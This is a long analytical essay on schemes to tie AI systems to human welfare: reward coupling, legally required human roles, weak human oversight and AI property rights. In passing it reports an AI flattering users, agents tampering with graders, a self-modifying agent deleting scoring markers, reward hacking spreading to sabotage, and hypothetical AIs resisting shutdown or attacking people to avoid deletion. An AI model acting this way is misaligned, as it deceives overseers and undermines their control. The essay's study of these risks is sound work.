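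In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues propose giving AI a sense of self and then empathy, so that it treats others' interests as its own, with human oversight as a second safeguard. They give no formula for this. Early experiments by some of the same researchers suggest that agents built this way sometimes put others first. Zeng and colleagues admit, however, that nothing guarantees harmony with a superintelligence, and they see no reason why one would keep conventional human values. They want people and AI to revise their values together.

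### Measuring how people fare

Every version needs some way to tell how people are doing, and flourishing is very hard to measure. The Global Flourishing Study surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries about matters such as happiness, health, meaning and relationships. In its first results, published in 2025, Indonesia scored highest and Japan lowest, although people in Japan are much richer and live much longer. Indonesians may lead better lives, or Japanese people may rate similar lives lower. An AI rewarded according to the survey would treat the gap as real in either case.

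Heitzig and Potham chose power partly to avoid such disputes, since preferences change and observers can't reliably infer them. But a lonely man with money and free time could have a great deal of power by their measure. A contented monk who has given up most of his options would have less than before, and the robot would have a reason to restore those options.

Each of Yoshida and Man's agents learned to read its partner's outward signs by first studying its own, and both agents showed hunger in the same way. When the researchers left this ability untrained, coupled pairs in the corridor game survived for only about 1,100 to 1,600 steps. An AI judging people lacks this advantage, because it cannot learn what a wince means from its own pain.

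Rough measures may often be good enough. Doctors use a scale from 0 to 10 to treat pain, and people can recognise a famine without a theory of the good life. A reward that penalised only starvation, injury and imprisonment would avoid most of the arguments about flourishing, but it would leave everything else in people's lives subject to whatever other goals the AI had.

### Raising the score without helping

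A measure that tracks welfare well today may stop doing so once a capable system tries to raise it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Users had rewarded the model for pleasing them, which did not always help them. OpenAI's agents that tampered with their grader in 2026 sought reward more directly.

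Heitzig and Potham identify similar risks in their own proposal. Their robot might mislead people about one another if that led them to act in ways that increased their measured power. Although it would have no payoff of its own, it could still resist being switched off. It would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it rated its own help highly enough, it might disable the pause button too. It could also become more powerful than the people it served, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand.

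Their remedy is "soft" maximisation, in which the robot prefers actions with higher scores but does not always pick the highest, so it is less likely to raise the score in extreme ways. They also suggest penalising the robot for misleading people about each other, though that deals only with a trick they have already thought of.

Assistance games offer a better defence because the AI treats a rating as evidence about what people want, not as the thing to maximise. An assistant could then discount a thumbs-up that it had earned through flattery, but only if it had an accurate model of how people's ratings differ from what they want. If the model left out the fact that people enjoy flattery, the assistant would not discount the thumbs-up.

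### Learning something other than the reward

Even a perfect measure of human welfare would only determine which behaviour training reinforced. A model trained on it might learn to seek something that usually accompanied welfare in training, such as praise. If the model then found a way to get praise without helping people, it might do that instead.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training can produce aims nobody rewarded. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that earned it no reward, such as sabotaging code for safety research. They largely prevented this wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Developers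 may therefore be able to limit such effects, at least those they know to look for.

A stronger reply is to write the coupling into the program instead of relying on training to instil it. Sanyal's agent calculates its partner's distress and uses the result every time it chooses an action, so what it pursues is the same as its reward. Heitzig and Potham similarly assume a robot that plans by an explicit formula. The most capable current systems are trained neural networks with no such formula. Even a planner with the right formula would depend on a learned model of the world, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could make that model convenient but inaccurate. If the model wrongly showed that people had plenty of choices, the robot would have little reason to give them more.

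### Successors without the coupling

An AI that helps to build its successor could leave out the coupling. When Sanyal switched off only the coupling in his experiments, the agent stopped helping altogether. In the corridor game, the agent's final energy rose from 0.605 to 0.745 units, while its partner's fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported a related case in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They built a coding agent that rewrites its own program and tests the new versions. When they scored it on whether it falsely claimed to have used its tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring relied on, without solving the problem of false claims. This showed that a self-modifying system can disable a check that its designers wanted to keep, although the agent changed only the program around a fixed language model and had no concern for people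 that it could have deleted.

The best reply is that an AI that really pursued human welfare would want its successors to pursue it too. A father who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to them, even if it saved him a fortune. Similarly, an AI whose reward is tied to how people fare would expect a successor without that tie to treat people worse, and would count that as a loss.

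This reply works only if training has already made the AI pursue people's welfare. An AI that had learned to seek praise would pass on the desire for praise. What the reward is tied to can also change, even if it is still called by the same name. If people and AI revise their values together, as Zeng and colleagues propose, an AI rewarded for satisfying those values would have a reason to steer people towards ones that were easier to satisfy.

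### The alignment problem in another form

Reward coupling restates the alignment problem. A coupled AI's payoff follows Mohseni's formula, with w replacing α, which stands for the AI's alignment. Developers who could reliably set w in an advanced AI would already know how to align it. The laboratory experiments mostly avoid this difficulty because the researchers controlled the reward and the agents could not change it.

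The restatement is still useful because it treats alignment as a matter of degree. When b = 10 and c = 2, an AI that gives people's payoff slightly more than a sixth of the weight will help them, so perfect devotion isn't necessary. But the required weight rises with what the AI could gain by harming people. If it could gain 990 by reducing people's payoff by 10, only a weight above 0.99 would stop it. More capable systems are likely to have more such opportunities, which makes them more dangerous and leaves less margin for error.

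Many people want shared fate as a backup in case training leaves an AI indifferent to people. Coupling also fails in that case, because it relies on the same training to make the AI care about people. An indifferent AI that still needed human technicians, by contrast, would have a reason to keep them alive.

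## Making people a required part of AI-run institutions

A rule can make an AI need people even where those people have no special skill. In Germany, for example, a contract to sell a house is valid only if a notary records it. A competent clerk could draft the same contract, but the land registry won't transfer the house without the notary's deed.

The notary is indispensable because the registry will not act without her deed. The bond therefore depends on whoever runs the registry. If an AI ran it too, and nobody checked that AI, the notary would be needed only as long as the AI kept requiring her deed.

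### What people could withhold

Joint sign-off is the simplest device. A bank might let an AI prepare every payment but require two officers to approve any above a million euros. A power company could likewise require two engineers to approve an AI's order to cut power to a district. The directors can drop such a requirement if it is only company policy, but if it is law, a regulator or a parliament has to repeal it.

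A vote or a veto lets people give or withhold consent to a policy. A veto can only block change, so it protects people only while the status quo is tolerable. Residents with a veto over an AI-run water company could block a price rise but couldn't make the company repair a pipe. Anyone with the power to amend the company's charter could also remove the veto.

The law can also reserve legal personality and liability for humans. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every company director to be human. An AI could do all of a board's work, but a person would have to hold the seat and answer in court for what the company did. If nobody agreed to serve, the company would have no board that could lawfully act. Only the legislature can change this rule, though founders can look for a place with a looser one to register their company.

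Finally, a developer could build a system whose training cannot continue until people have rated its answers. If the raters stopped working, the system would stop learning, but the version already trained would keep working, so the raters could influence only later versions. The developer can also remove this requirement without asking anyone, and can already get many of the ratings from a model instead by using constitutional AI, a training method the AI company Anthropic described in 2022.

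All these devices make an AI need somebody's consent, which is different from making it depend on people's wellbeing. If a payment system requires signatures from 200 officers, an indifferent AI might get them by treating the officers well, but it might also flatter them, mislead them about what they were signing, or have those who refused moved to another department. It would not need consent from the rest of the population. A general vote would include everyone, but each person's consent would count for very little.

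### The single-organism essay

The online essay that proposes co-evolution into a single organism claims that a partnership built on such requirements is the only stable future that includes people. It sorts the possibilities into five regimes:

- Adversary: AI and people are in conflict.
- Slave: people command powerful AI systems as property.
- Isolated Mind: AI can give advice but has almost no means of acting.
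- God: AI runs everything important and people live as its dependants.
- Partner: AI is built into human institutions, needs human input to function, and cannot steer the whole without the other parts.

Four measures are supposed to make the partnership last. No model or organisation could move money, launch weapons or control infrastructure without cryptographic sign-off from several human-supervised systems running different code. AI systems would improve greatly by using decades of private data from particular groups of people, so they would become less capable if they left. In training, AI systems would earn a high reward only if they regularly received feedback from varied people who held a veto. Competition among many AI systems would prevent any one from dominating.

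Some of these devices would bind an AI to people less tightly than the essay suggests. Under the first, the approval comes from systems that people supervise, and the supervisor may see only a summary. The second makes switching harder, but an AI would keep the data it already had, so people could withhold only new data. The fourth gives people nothing to withhold, since ten rival AI systems could check one another without human involvement.

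The essay argues against two of the other regimes, enslaving AI and isolating it. It says organisations that give AI more freedom will do better than those that do either, so others will have to follow. This argument is plausible and doesn't depend on how anyone defines the regimes.

Its case against the God regime depends much more on definitions. The essay concedes that rule by AI could be stable from the AI's side. It rules the regime out because people would lose their leverage and might one day be discarded, and because it counts a future as including people only if they remain "meaningful agents". Someone who counted well-kept dependants as included would have two stable candidates. The risk that an AI might later discard people is a good reason to avoid the God regime, but it does not show that the regime would collapse.

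Partner is stable almost entirely by definition. If no part can dominate and the AI cannot function without people, then an arrangement in which the AI took over would no longer be Partner. Whether a real partnership would stay that way is an open question. The pressure that breaks the Slave regime applies here too, because a firm that drops human sign-off can act faster than one that waits for it. The essay says its safeguards "must be built early and defended", but it defines a stable regime as one that a system tends to settle into under realistic incentives, and such a regime would not need defending.

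The essay's biological analogies do not show that an AI would depend on people. Figs and their wasps have depended on each other for tens of millions of years without either living in the other's cells, which contradicts the essay's claim that only endosymbiotic relationships have lasted. The essay also compares people to the cells of a body, which can die or become inflamed when the brain's signals harm them, so that a brain lasts only if it suits its cells. This comparison works only if an AI would suffer from people's resistance as a brain suffers from dying cells, but that dependence is what the essay set out to establish. The essay describes itself as a conceptual exploration and has no formal model.

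### The equations of conditional mutualism

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* presents a formal model of what it calls conditional mutualism under governance. The model describes each person and AI system by its physical viability, the trust around it and its social legitimacy, and also describes each AI system by its level of development. A score, J, adds up safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development, and subtracts conflict. In the model, society moves in whatever direction raises J fastest.

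For a single quantity x, such as one person's viability, the equation reduces to

rate of change of x = b − a × x − ν × x³.

Here b is outside support, ν limits runaway growth, and a is the strength of everything that restrains x, including governance, minus the strength of mutual benefit. With b = 2, a = 1 and ν = 1, x settles at 1 from any starting point, because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If mutual benefit outweighs restraint, a is negative, and where x settles can depend on where it starts. With b = 0, a = −1 and ν = 1, x settles at 1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below zero.

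The paper's main theorem extends this result to many quantities. If restraint outweighs mutual benefit, society has one resting point and always reaches it. The paper calls any resting point a "coexistence equilibrium", regardless of how people fare there. For instance, when b = 0 and a = 1, x settles at zero, and a society in which people had no viability would still meet the definition.

Governance makes the theorem's condition easier to satisfy, and the paper presents this as evidence that governance stabilises coexistence. But the conflict term has the same effect, because it too counts as restraint. More restraint can also lower the resting point. In the first example, raising a from 1 to 9 moves it from 1 to about 0.22.

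Two assumptions matter more for shared fate. The first is that people and AI systems all act to raise the same score, J, as if a landlord and a tenant each adjusted the rent in whichever direction was better for the pair. The paper proves that J never falls, but this follows directly from assuming that everyone acts to raise it. The equations do not include an AI with goals of its own, which is the case that worries people.

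The second lies in how the model measures reciprocity. It scores how well an AI's supplies match a person's demands, scores the reverse, and averages the two. If the AI supplies everything a person wants and the person supplies nothing the AI wants, the average is still about 0.5. The model then uses this average for the benefit to each side. So in the equations, an AI that had stopped needing people would still benefit from them.

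The simulations use a simpler set of equations with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. In the standard setting, an index of coexistence reached 0.991. It fell to 0.320 in the setting with no governance, where AI came to dominate, and to 0.352 in the one with too much governance, where AI hardly developed. After a shock to governance, the over-governed society took 85 units of time to recover, while the standard one recovered from every shock within about seven.

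The paper then runs the standard model from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and initial governance. Of these runs, 52.5 per cent ended in coexistence, 40.5 per cent in AI domination, and 7 per cent in a state of little benefit to anyone. These figures are not probabilities, because they depend on how wide a range of starting points was tested. Because the runs reached three different outcomes, the simulated society does not satisfy the theorem, which allows only one. The starting level of AI development mattered most, and low or moderate levels led to coexistence under most starting levels of governance. This gives some support to setting up the rules early, but only within the model, whose numbers, as the paper acknowledges, do not come from any real society.

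The model also represents governance as a quantity that regains strength at a fixed rate. It doesn't account for people repealing rules, postponing them or persuading a governor to veto them.

### Laws that require a person

The best-known rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it for faults and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to override the system or stop it.

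Most of Article 14 is much weaker than joint sign-off, because the system can carry on even if its overseer does nothing, whereas a payment that needs two signatures can't go ahead until both people sign. The exception is biometric identification, such as matching a face to a watch list, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An annotated online copy of *Article 14* exempts police, border and asylum authorities from this rule where EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate.

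Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, just before most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect, EU legislators postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both behind schedule. The rules generally won't apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless someone significantly changes its design.

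California's rule is narrower but comes closer to requiring a person to sign off. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a worker for scanning too few parcels. If the manager cannot corroborate the recommendation, or finds it misleading, the company may not use it.

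However, the manager may check the recommendation using the same data that produced it. An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. The signed law also leaves "primarily" undefined and sets the civil penalty at $500 per violation, though public prosecutors can seek more in court. A union can waive the requirement in a collective agreement that offers certain other protections.

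Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before. It covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reported that he objected to burdening businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". Another new California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

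Legislators wrote these laws to protect workers, patients and suspects from careless employers and officials, not to make AI systems need people. But the laws show that a legislature can require a human decision where a machine could do the job, and that it can easily delay or narrow that requirement.

### How the role becomes a formality

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, because they fail to spot bad recommendations and often make matters worse when they overrule the algorithm. He also argued that the policies do harm, because having a person involved makes a faulty system look acceptable and gives the agency someone to blame.

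A later experiment supports him. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, and both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. The decisions were hypothetical. A loan officer with a real customer might take more care, but would probably also have less time.

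Human oversight can be weaker in practice than in laboratory studies. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a program that flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor had signed every rejection, as Cigna's procedure required. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and described the process as a way to speed up payment for routine tests.

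Better AI makes each error harder for a reviewer to catch, because she sees fewer of them. If a system is wrong once in 20 cases, someone who checks 100 a day will see about five errors a day and learn what they look like. If it is wrong once in 5,000, she will see about one every ten weeks, after approving thousands of correct answers has made clicking "approve" a habit.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reported on Claude Code, a programming agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer and by default asks before taking certain actions. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Anthropic said in a separate 2026 post that users accepted 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. That post described a new "auto mode", in which software makes many of those decisions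 instead of the user.

Users may have read the requests and still accepted 93 per cent of them, since most may have been harmless. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention. But it means the agent no longer waits for their approval. In this case the users and the company gave up that requirement themselves, because it was tedious.

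### Being required and having influence

A person can be formally required, in that a decision cannot take effect without her, and still have little influence on what is decided. British bills become law only with the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, so the requirement gives the monarch almost no say over legislation.

A formal role can still be worth having. The British monarchy has held one comfortably for three centuries, and an AI that needed human sign-off would have some reason to keep a human available to give it. But the signer lacks bargaining power, which comes from being able to block a decision by refusing. If an institution can replace an officer who refuses with one who won't, the AI still needs an officer, but not that particular one. In Barclay's terms, it has little reason to protect someone so easily replaced.

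Liability makes this worse when the person held liable has no influence over the decisions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A human director who signs whatever an AI proposes would take the blame for it. The director would have a strong reason to want real control, but the law that made her liable would not give her any.

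Courts can treat a decision as automated even when a human formally makes it. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the credit scores that the German agency SCHUFA sells to lenders, and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank clerk who merely passes on the result therefore does not make the decision a human one, though companies had assumed that the restriction did not apply if a human took the last step.

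### Keeping the role real

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that people can do the oversight it plans. The public would then review the agency's case. Many of the policies he studied would have failed this test because they assumed, without evidence, that a person would notice mistakes.

Institutions can also keep testing reviewers after they start the job. Airport security equipment inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to measure how many each screener catches. A benefits office could add wrong recommendations to its reviewers' queue and correct them before they affected anyone. If the reviewers caught only one in ten, the office would know that requiring human review did little to prevent errors.

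The order of work also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making people think before they took an AI's advice, such as having them decide before seeing it. These methods reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but participants liked them least. People may therefore choose to remove the steps that make their judgement matter, as with Claude Code's requests for permission.

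Reviewers also need enough time, which is expensive. Spending five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 rejections would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Reviewers must also be able to refuse safely. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that specialists want overseers to have training and authority as well as an understanding of AI. Judges have a stronger safeguard, secure tenure, which lets them rule against the government that pays them.

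Requiring a human role doesn't help if one party can abolish it. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* recommends spreading oversight among developers, the organisations that use AI, professional bodies, regulators and the public. For a bank, this could mean that its charter, its licence and the law all require a person to approve large payments, so that removing the requirement would take the agreement of shareholders, the regulator and parliament. Each added safeguard would make the requirement harder to drop quickly, but also harder to fix if it were a bad one. The bank would also be slower than rivals without the rule.

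## Trade and property rights as a bond between humans and AI

Some lawyers and philosophers propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that the systems could pursue their goals by buying what they need. Both parties to a free bargain expect to profit, which gives them a reason to keep trading, and AI systems that attacked people would lose their customers and suppliers. A rule requiring human signatures creates the opposite incentive, because a bank that has to wait for them gains by dropping the rule.

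The most detailed case comes from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, have partly different goals and can anticipate what people will do. Their argument doesn't require these systems to be conscious. Legal systems almost everywhere let corporations, which aren't conscious, own property, make contracts and sue.

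### Why each side would strike first

Under present law an AI system is its owner's property. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain the first. The police and courts would take the owner's side. A deleted system achieves none of its goals, so a capable one has reason to resist its owner and everyone who might help its owner. Each side also has reason to disable the other permanently, because a partly defeated opponent can strike back.

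Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by also holding back. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

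Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might help, if it made obeying people more attractive than fighting them. In one version of the game, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and the people who exploit its work get 3,500, so neither side gains by changing course. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because people would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. People would also lose something each time they honoured the right, so an AI would doubt that they would keep doing so.

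### How small bargains change the payoffs

The two sides can't solve the problem with a peace treaty, because a successful attack would leave no independent court to enforce it. But a court can enforce small bargains. For example, a company might give an AI computing time in return for a vaccine design, and either could sue if the other cheated.

Salib and Goldstein assume that each completed bargain gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would bring. Mutual attack is still a stable outcome, because a side that expects to be attacked does better to fight, so each side has to trust the other to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant AI systems the rights early, before the systems become dangerous, because giving up free labour would be a believable sign that people meant to cooperate.

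Giving AI systems a right to their earnings might not be costly in the long run. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that economies built on slavery or serfdom have grown much more slowly than free ones, and that denying AI systems this right would repeat the mistake. The comparison may not hold, because a company can retrain a reluctant AI, which a landlord couldn't do with a serf.

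The game also makes trade look safer than it is, because it treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. More bargains can make up for discounting later gains only if the discount is very small, though Salib and Goldstein say that they generally would. Suppose each bargain has a one-in-1,000 chance of being the last, perhaps because the AI finds a substitute for people or a new government cancels its rights. Each side can then expect about 1,000 bargains, worth 3,000 in total, which is less than it would gain by attacking. Trade is the better choice only if the chance is below six in 10,000.

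The game also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it forfeited everything it had earned by trading. A real attacker could keep much of those earnings. An AI that had already earned 5,001 would then compare another 5,000 from attacking with the value of future trade, which is V in Barclay's model of partnership. It would have to expect at least 1,667 more bargains for trading to be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation depends on trade having no fixed end.

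They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany traded with each other and still went to war in 1914. These cases also all involve people of similar abilities, so they don't show what happens when one side stops needing the other's work.

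### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even after AI becomes better at everything, because humans could still have a comparative advantage in some tasks. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less to do it than others would.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 units of A or 100 of B, while a person can make 1 of A or 2 of B. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up one unit of A for each unit of B it makes, while the person gives up only half a unit. If they trade at 0.75 of A per unit of B, the person can spend an hour making 2 units of B and exchange them for 1.5 of A, which is 0.5 more than she could have made herself. The AI also gains 0.5 of A, because it would have given up 2 of A to make those units of B itself.

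The AI will never give more than 1 unit of A for a unit of B, because it can make a unit of B itself by giving up 1 unit of A. The person therefore earns at most 2 units of A an hour, even if the AI becomes ten times as productive at both goods. If she needs 3 units of A for each hour she works to stay alive, trade does not sustain her, even though every trade leaves her better off than refusing it would.

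Horses faced this problem when tractors and lorries arrived. They could still do some work, but for most of them it was no longer worth the cost of their feed, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than four-fifths between 1915 and 1960.

The most an AI would pay for human work rises if AI improves faster at other tasks than at that work. An AI that could make 1,000 of A an hour but still only 100 of B would pay up to 10 of A for each B, so the person could earn up to 20 of A. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Steering repair robots would take computing time away from that search, so the AI might pay a human technician well to look after its servers.

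But the limit falls if the AI improves faster at the work people do. Once it can make 200 of B an hour and still only 100 of A, it will give no more than 0.5 of A for each B. The person then gets 1 of A, the same as if she made A herself, so there is nothing left to gain from trade.

### Whether the trade is worth the trouble

In her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade with Ants*, the researcher Katja Grace answered the argument that a far more capable AI might not trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. She wrote that ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning inside pipes or keeping other insects off crops. People don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't talk to each other, whereas people and AI can.

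Grace's reply rebuts the claim that the weaker side has nothing to offer. But a buyer also has to describe the job, wait for it, check it and correct any mistakes. In the example with A and B, an hour of the person's work creates a gain of only 1 unit of A for the two sides to share, which the AI could make in 36 seconds. If hiring and supervising the person for that hour takes the AI longer than 36 seconds, no wage makes the trade worthwhile. For an AI ten times as productive at both goods, the limit is 3.6 seconds.

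An AI could leave the supervision of human workers to a small program that needs little computing power, much as delivery companies use software to direct couriers. That would keep some trade with people worthwhile, provided the program could catch their mistakes and the AI didn't have to wait long for their work.

### When people's resources are worth more than their work

People also occupy land and use energy that an AI might want. Suppose an AI gains 0.5 units of value from an hour of a person's work but could produce 3 units with the resources that keep her alive for that hour. The AI would be better off taking those resources, unless doing so used up more than the 2.5 units it stood to gain.

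Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do best to seize the power supply and let people starve. They are more hopeful about an AI short of computer chips, because people don't need advanced chips to live and could do other work while the AI used its chips for whatever it valued most. They add that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and end its energy shortage. It might, but energy could become scarce again if the AI kept making more chips to use the new power.

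An AI could also buy the resources. Salib and Goldstein point out that this gives it a reason to trade even if it has no use for human labour, but the reason lasts only until it has bought them.

The damage a war would do gives people some protection. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. The terms get much worse for people if the AI is stronger. If the AI would win 99 times in 100 and a war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, it could expect about 98 per cent from fighting and would reject any peace that left people more than 2 per cent. People could live well on 2 per cent of a much richer world, but they would get that share because war is destructive, not because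 of anything they sold.

On a more optimistic view, agents able to harm one another usually settle into mutualism or avoidance. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away. Swimmers avoid jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them. On this view, greater ability is no reason to expect more attacks, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as attack.

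This is a fair objection to anyone who infers hostility from power alone. But an AI that avoids people gives up whatever it could have done with the resources it leaves them, and the better it is at using land and energy, the more it gives up. Swimmers can leave jellyfish alone because they rarely want anything jellyfish have, whereas farmers clear rainforests for the land, without any ill will towards the animals.

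### Who would enforce the contracts

Property rights last only while someone enforces them, and an AI strong enough to ignore the courts could ignore its contracts too. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself. They also accept that rights could make matters worse if a moderately capable AI used its earnings to become that powerful and then attacked. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay that takes up their proposal, concedes that giving legal rights to AIs that show signs of misalignment looks risky.

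To reduce the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI could lose money or its right to trade if it bought weapons, sought political influence or improved itself without human oversight. They would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. These duties could deter an AI that had something to lose, but someone would have to enforce them too.

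AI systems might want the law to survive. According to Provenance Brief's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs with property would become part of the existing system of ownership and come to rely on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that several separate AI systems would value legal protection from one another as well as from people, which would discourage any one of them from trying to dominate.

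Both arguments give AI systems a reason to want property law, but not necessarily to extend it to people. AI systems could respect one another's property and still take humans' property. In the nineteenth century, American settlers enforced land titles among themselves while their government took land from Native Americans.

Other critics worry that the law would protect AI too well. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who told the Guardian that giving AIs rights would mean people weren't allowed to shut them down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance rights against one another, and that the law would allow an off-switch as long as the AI received due process. This answers the legal worry, but an AI that expected to lose its hearing would still have a reason to strike first.

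### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

How long people will have something worth selling is partly a question for economists. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power, or "compute". The total amount of any kind of work is

L + Q/α,

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute assigned to it and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work.

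Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. Energy production might be bottleneck work and live theatre supplementary. As compute becomes more plentiful, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. AI could do that work too, but its compute is worth more elsewhere, so much of what people do may not be important enough to automate (Fortune, 2026).

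In the long run, a worker's wage approaches the value of the compute that would replace her. Suppose it takes 5 units of compute to reproduce an hour of a hairdresser's work, and each unit could earn $4 elsewhere. Her hourly wage settles at $20. If better robots cut the compute needed to 1 unit, her wage falls to $4. The limit of 2 in the example with A and B arises for the same reason, since the AI could make 2 units of A in the time it would take to make her 2 units of B. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading the model as a formal version of the argument that even a superintelligence could gain by trading with ants.

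In this result, wages don't have to fall to zero, or even below their present level, but they stop rising with the economy and may not cover the cost of living. Output eventually grows in line with compute, and labour's share of income approaches zero. For example, if wages come to $10 trillion a year and the income from compute to $90 trillion, workers receive 10 per cent. If compute then grows a hundredfold while wages stay the same, the workers' share falls to about 0.1 per cent. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe this as growth decoupled from human labour.

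### Wages and ownership

In an economy where labour earns 0.1 per cent of income, losing every human worker would reduce output by only about that much. Employing each person might still be profitable for the AI, but the combined gains would give it very little reason to protect people. A bond based on wages therefore weakens as compute grows and labour's share shrinks, even if everyone who wants a job has one.

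The other 99.9 per cent goes to whoever owns the compute. If people owned it, they could live very well without working, as some landlords do. But ownership doesn't make the AI need them. An AI that rented its hardware from people would gain if they disappeared, just as a tenant would be better off keeping the flat without paying rent, so it would have a motive to take that income from them.

Property gives AI systems something to lose, but the more compute they own, the less income is left for people. *Against Coercion* would give each AI inalienable ownership of the compute it needs to exist. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems start by earning computing time, but a system that saved enough could buy the machines. People who sold their machines would be paid once and then have only their wages.

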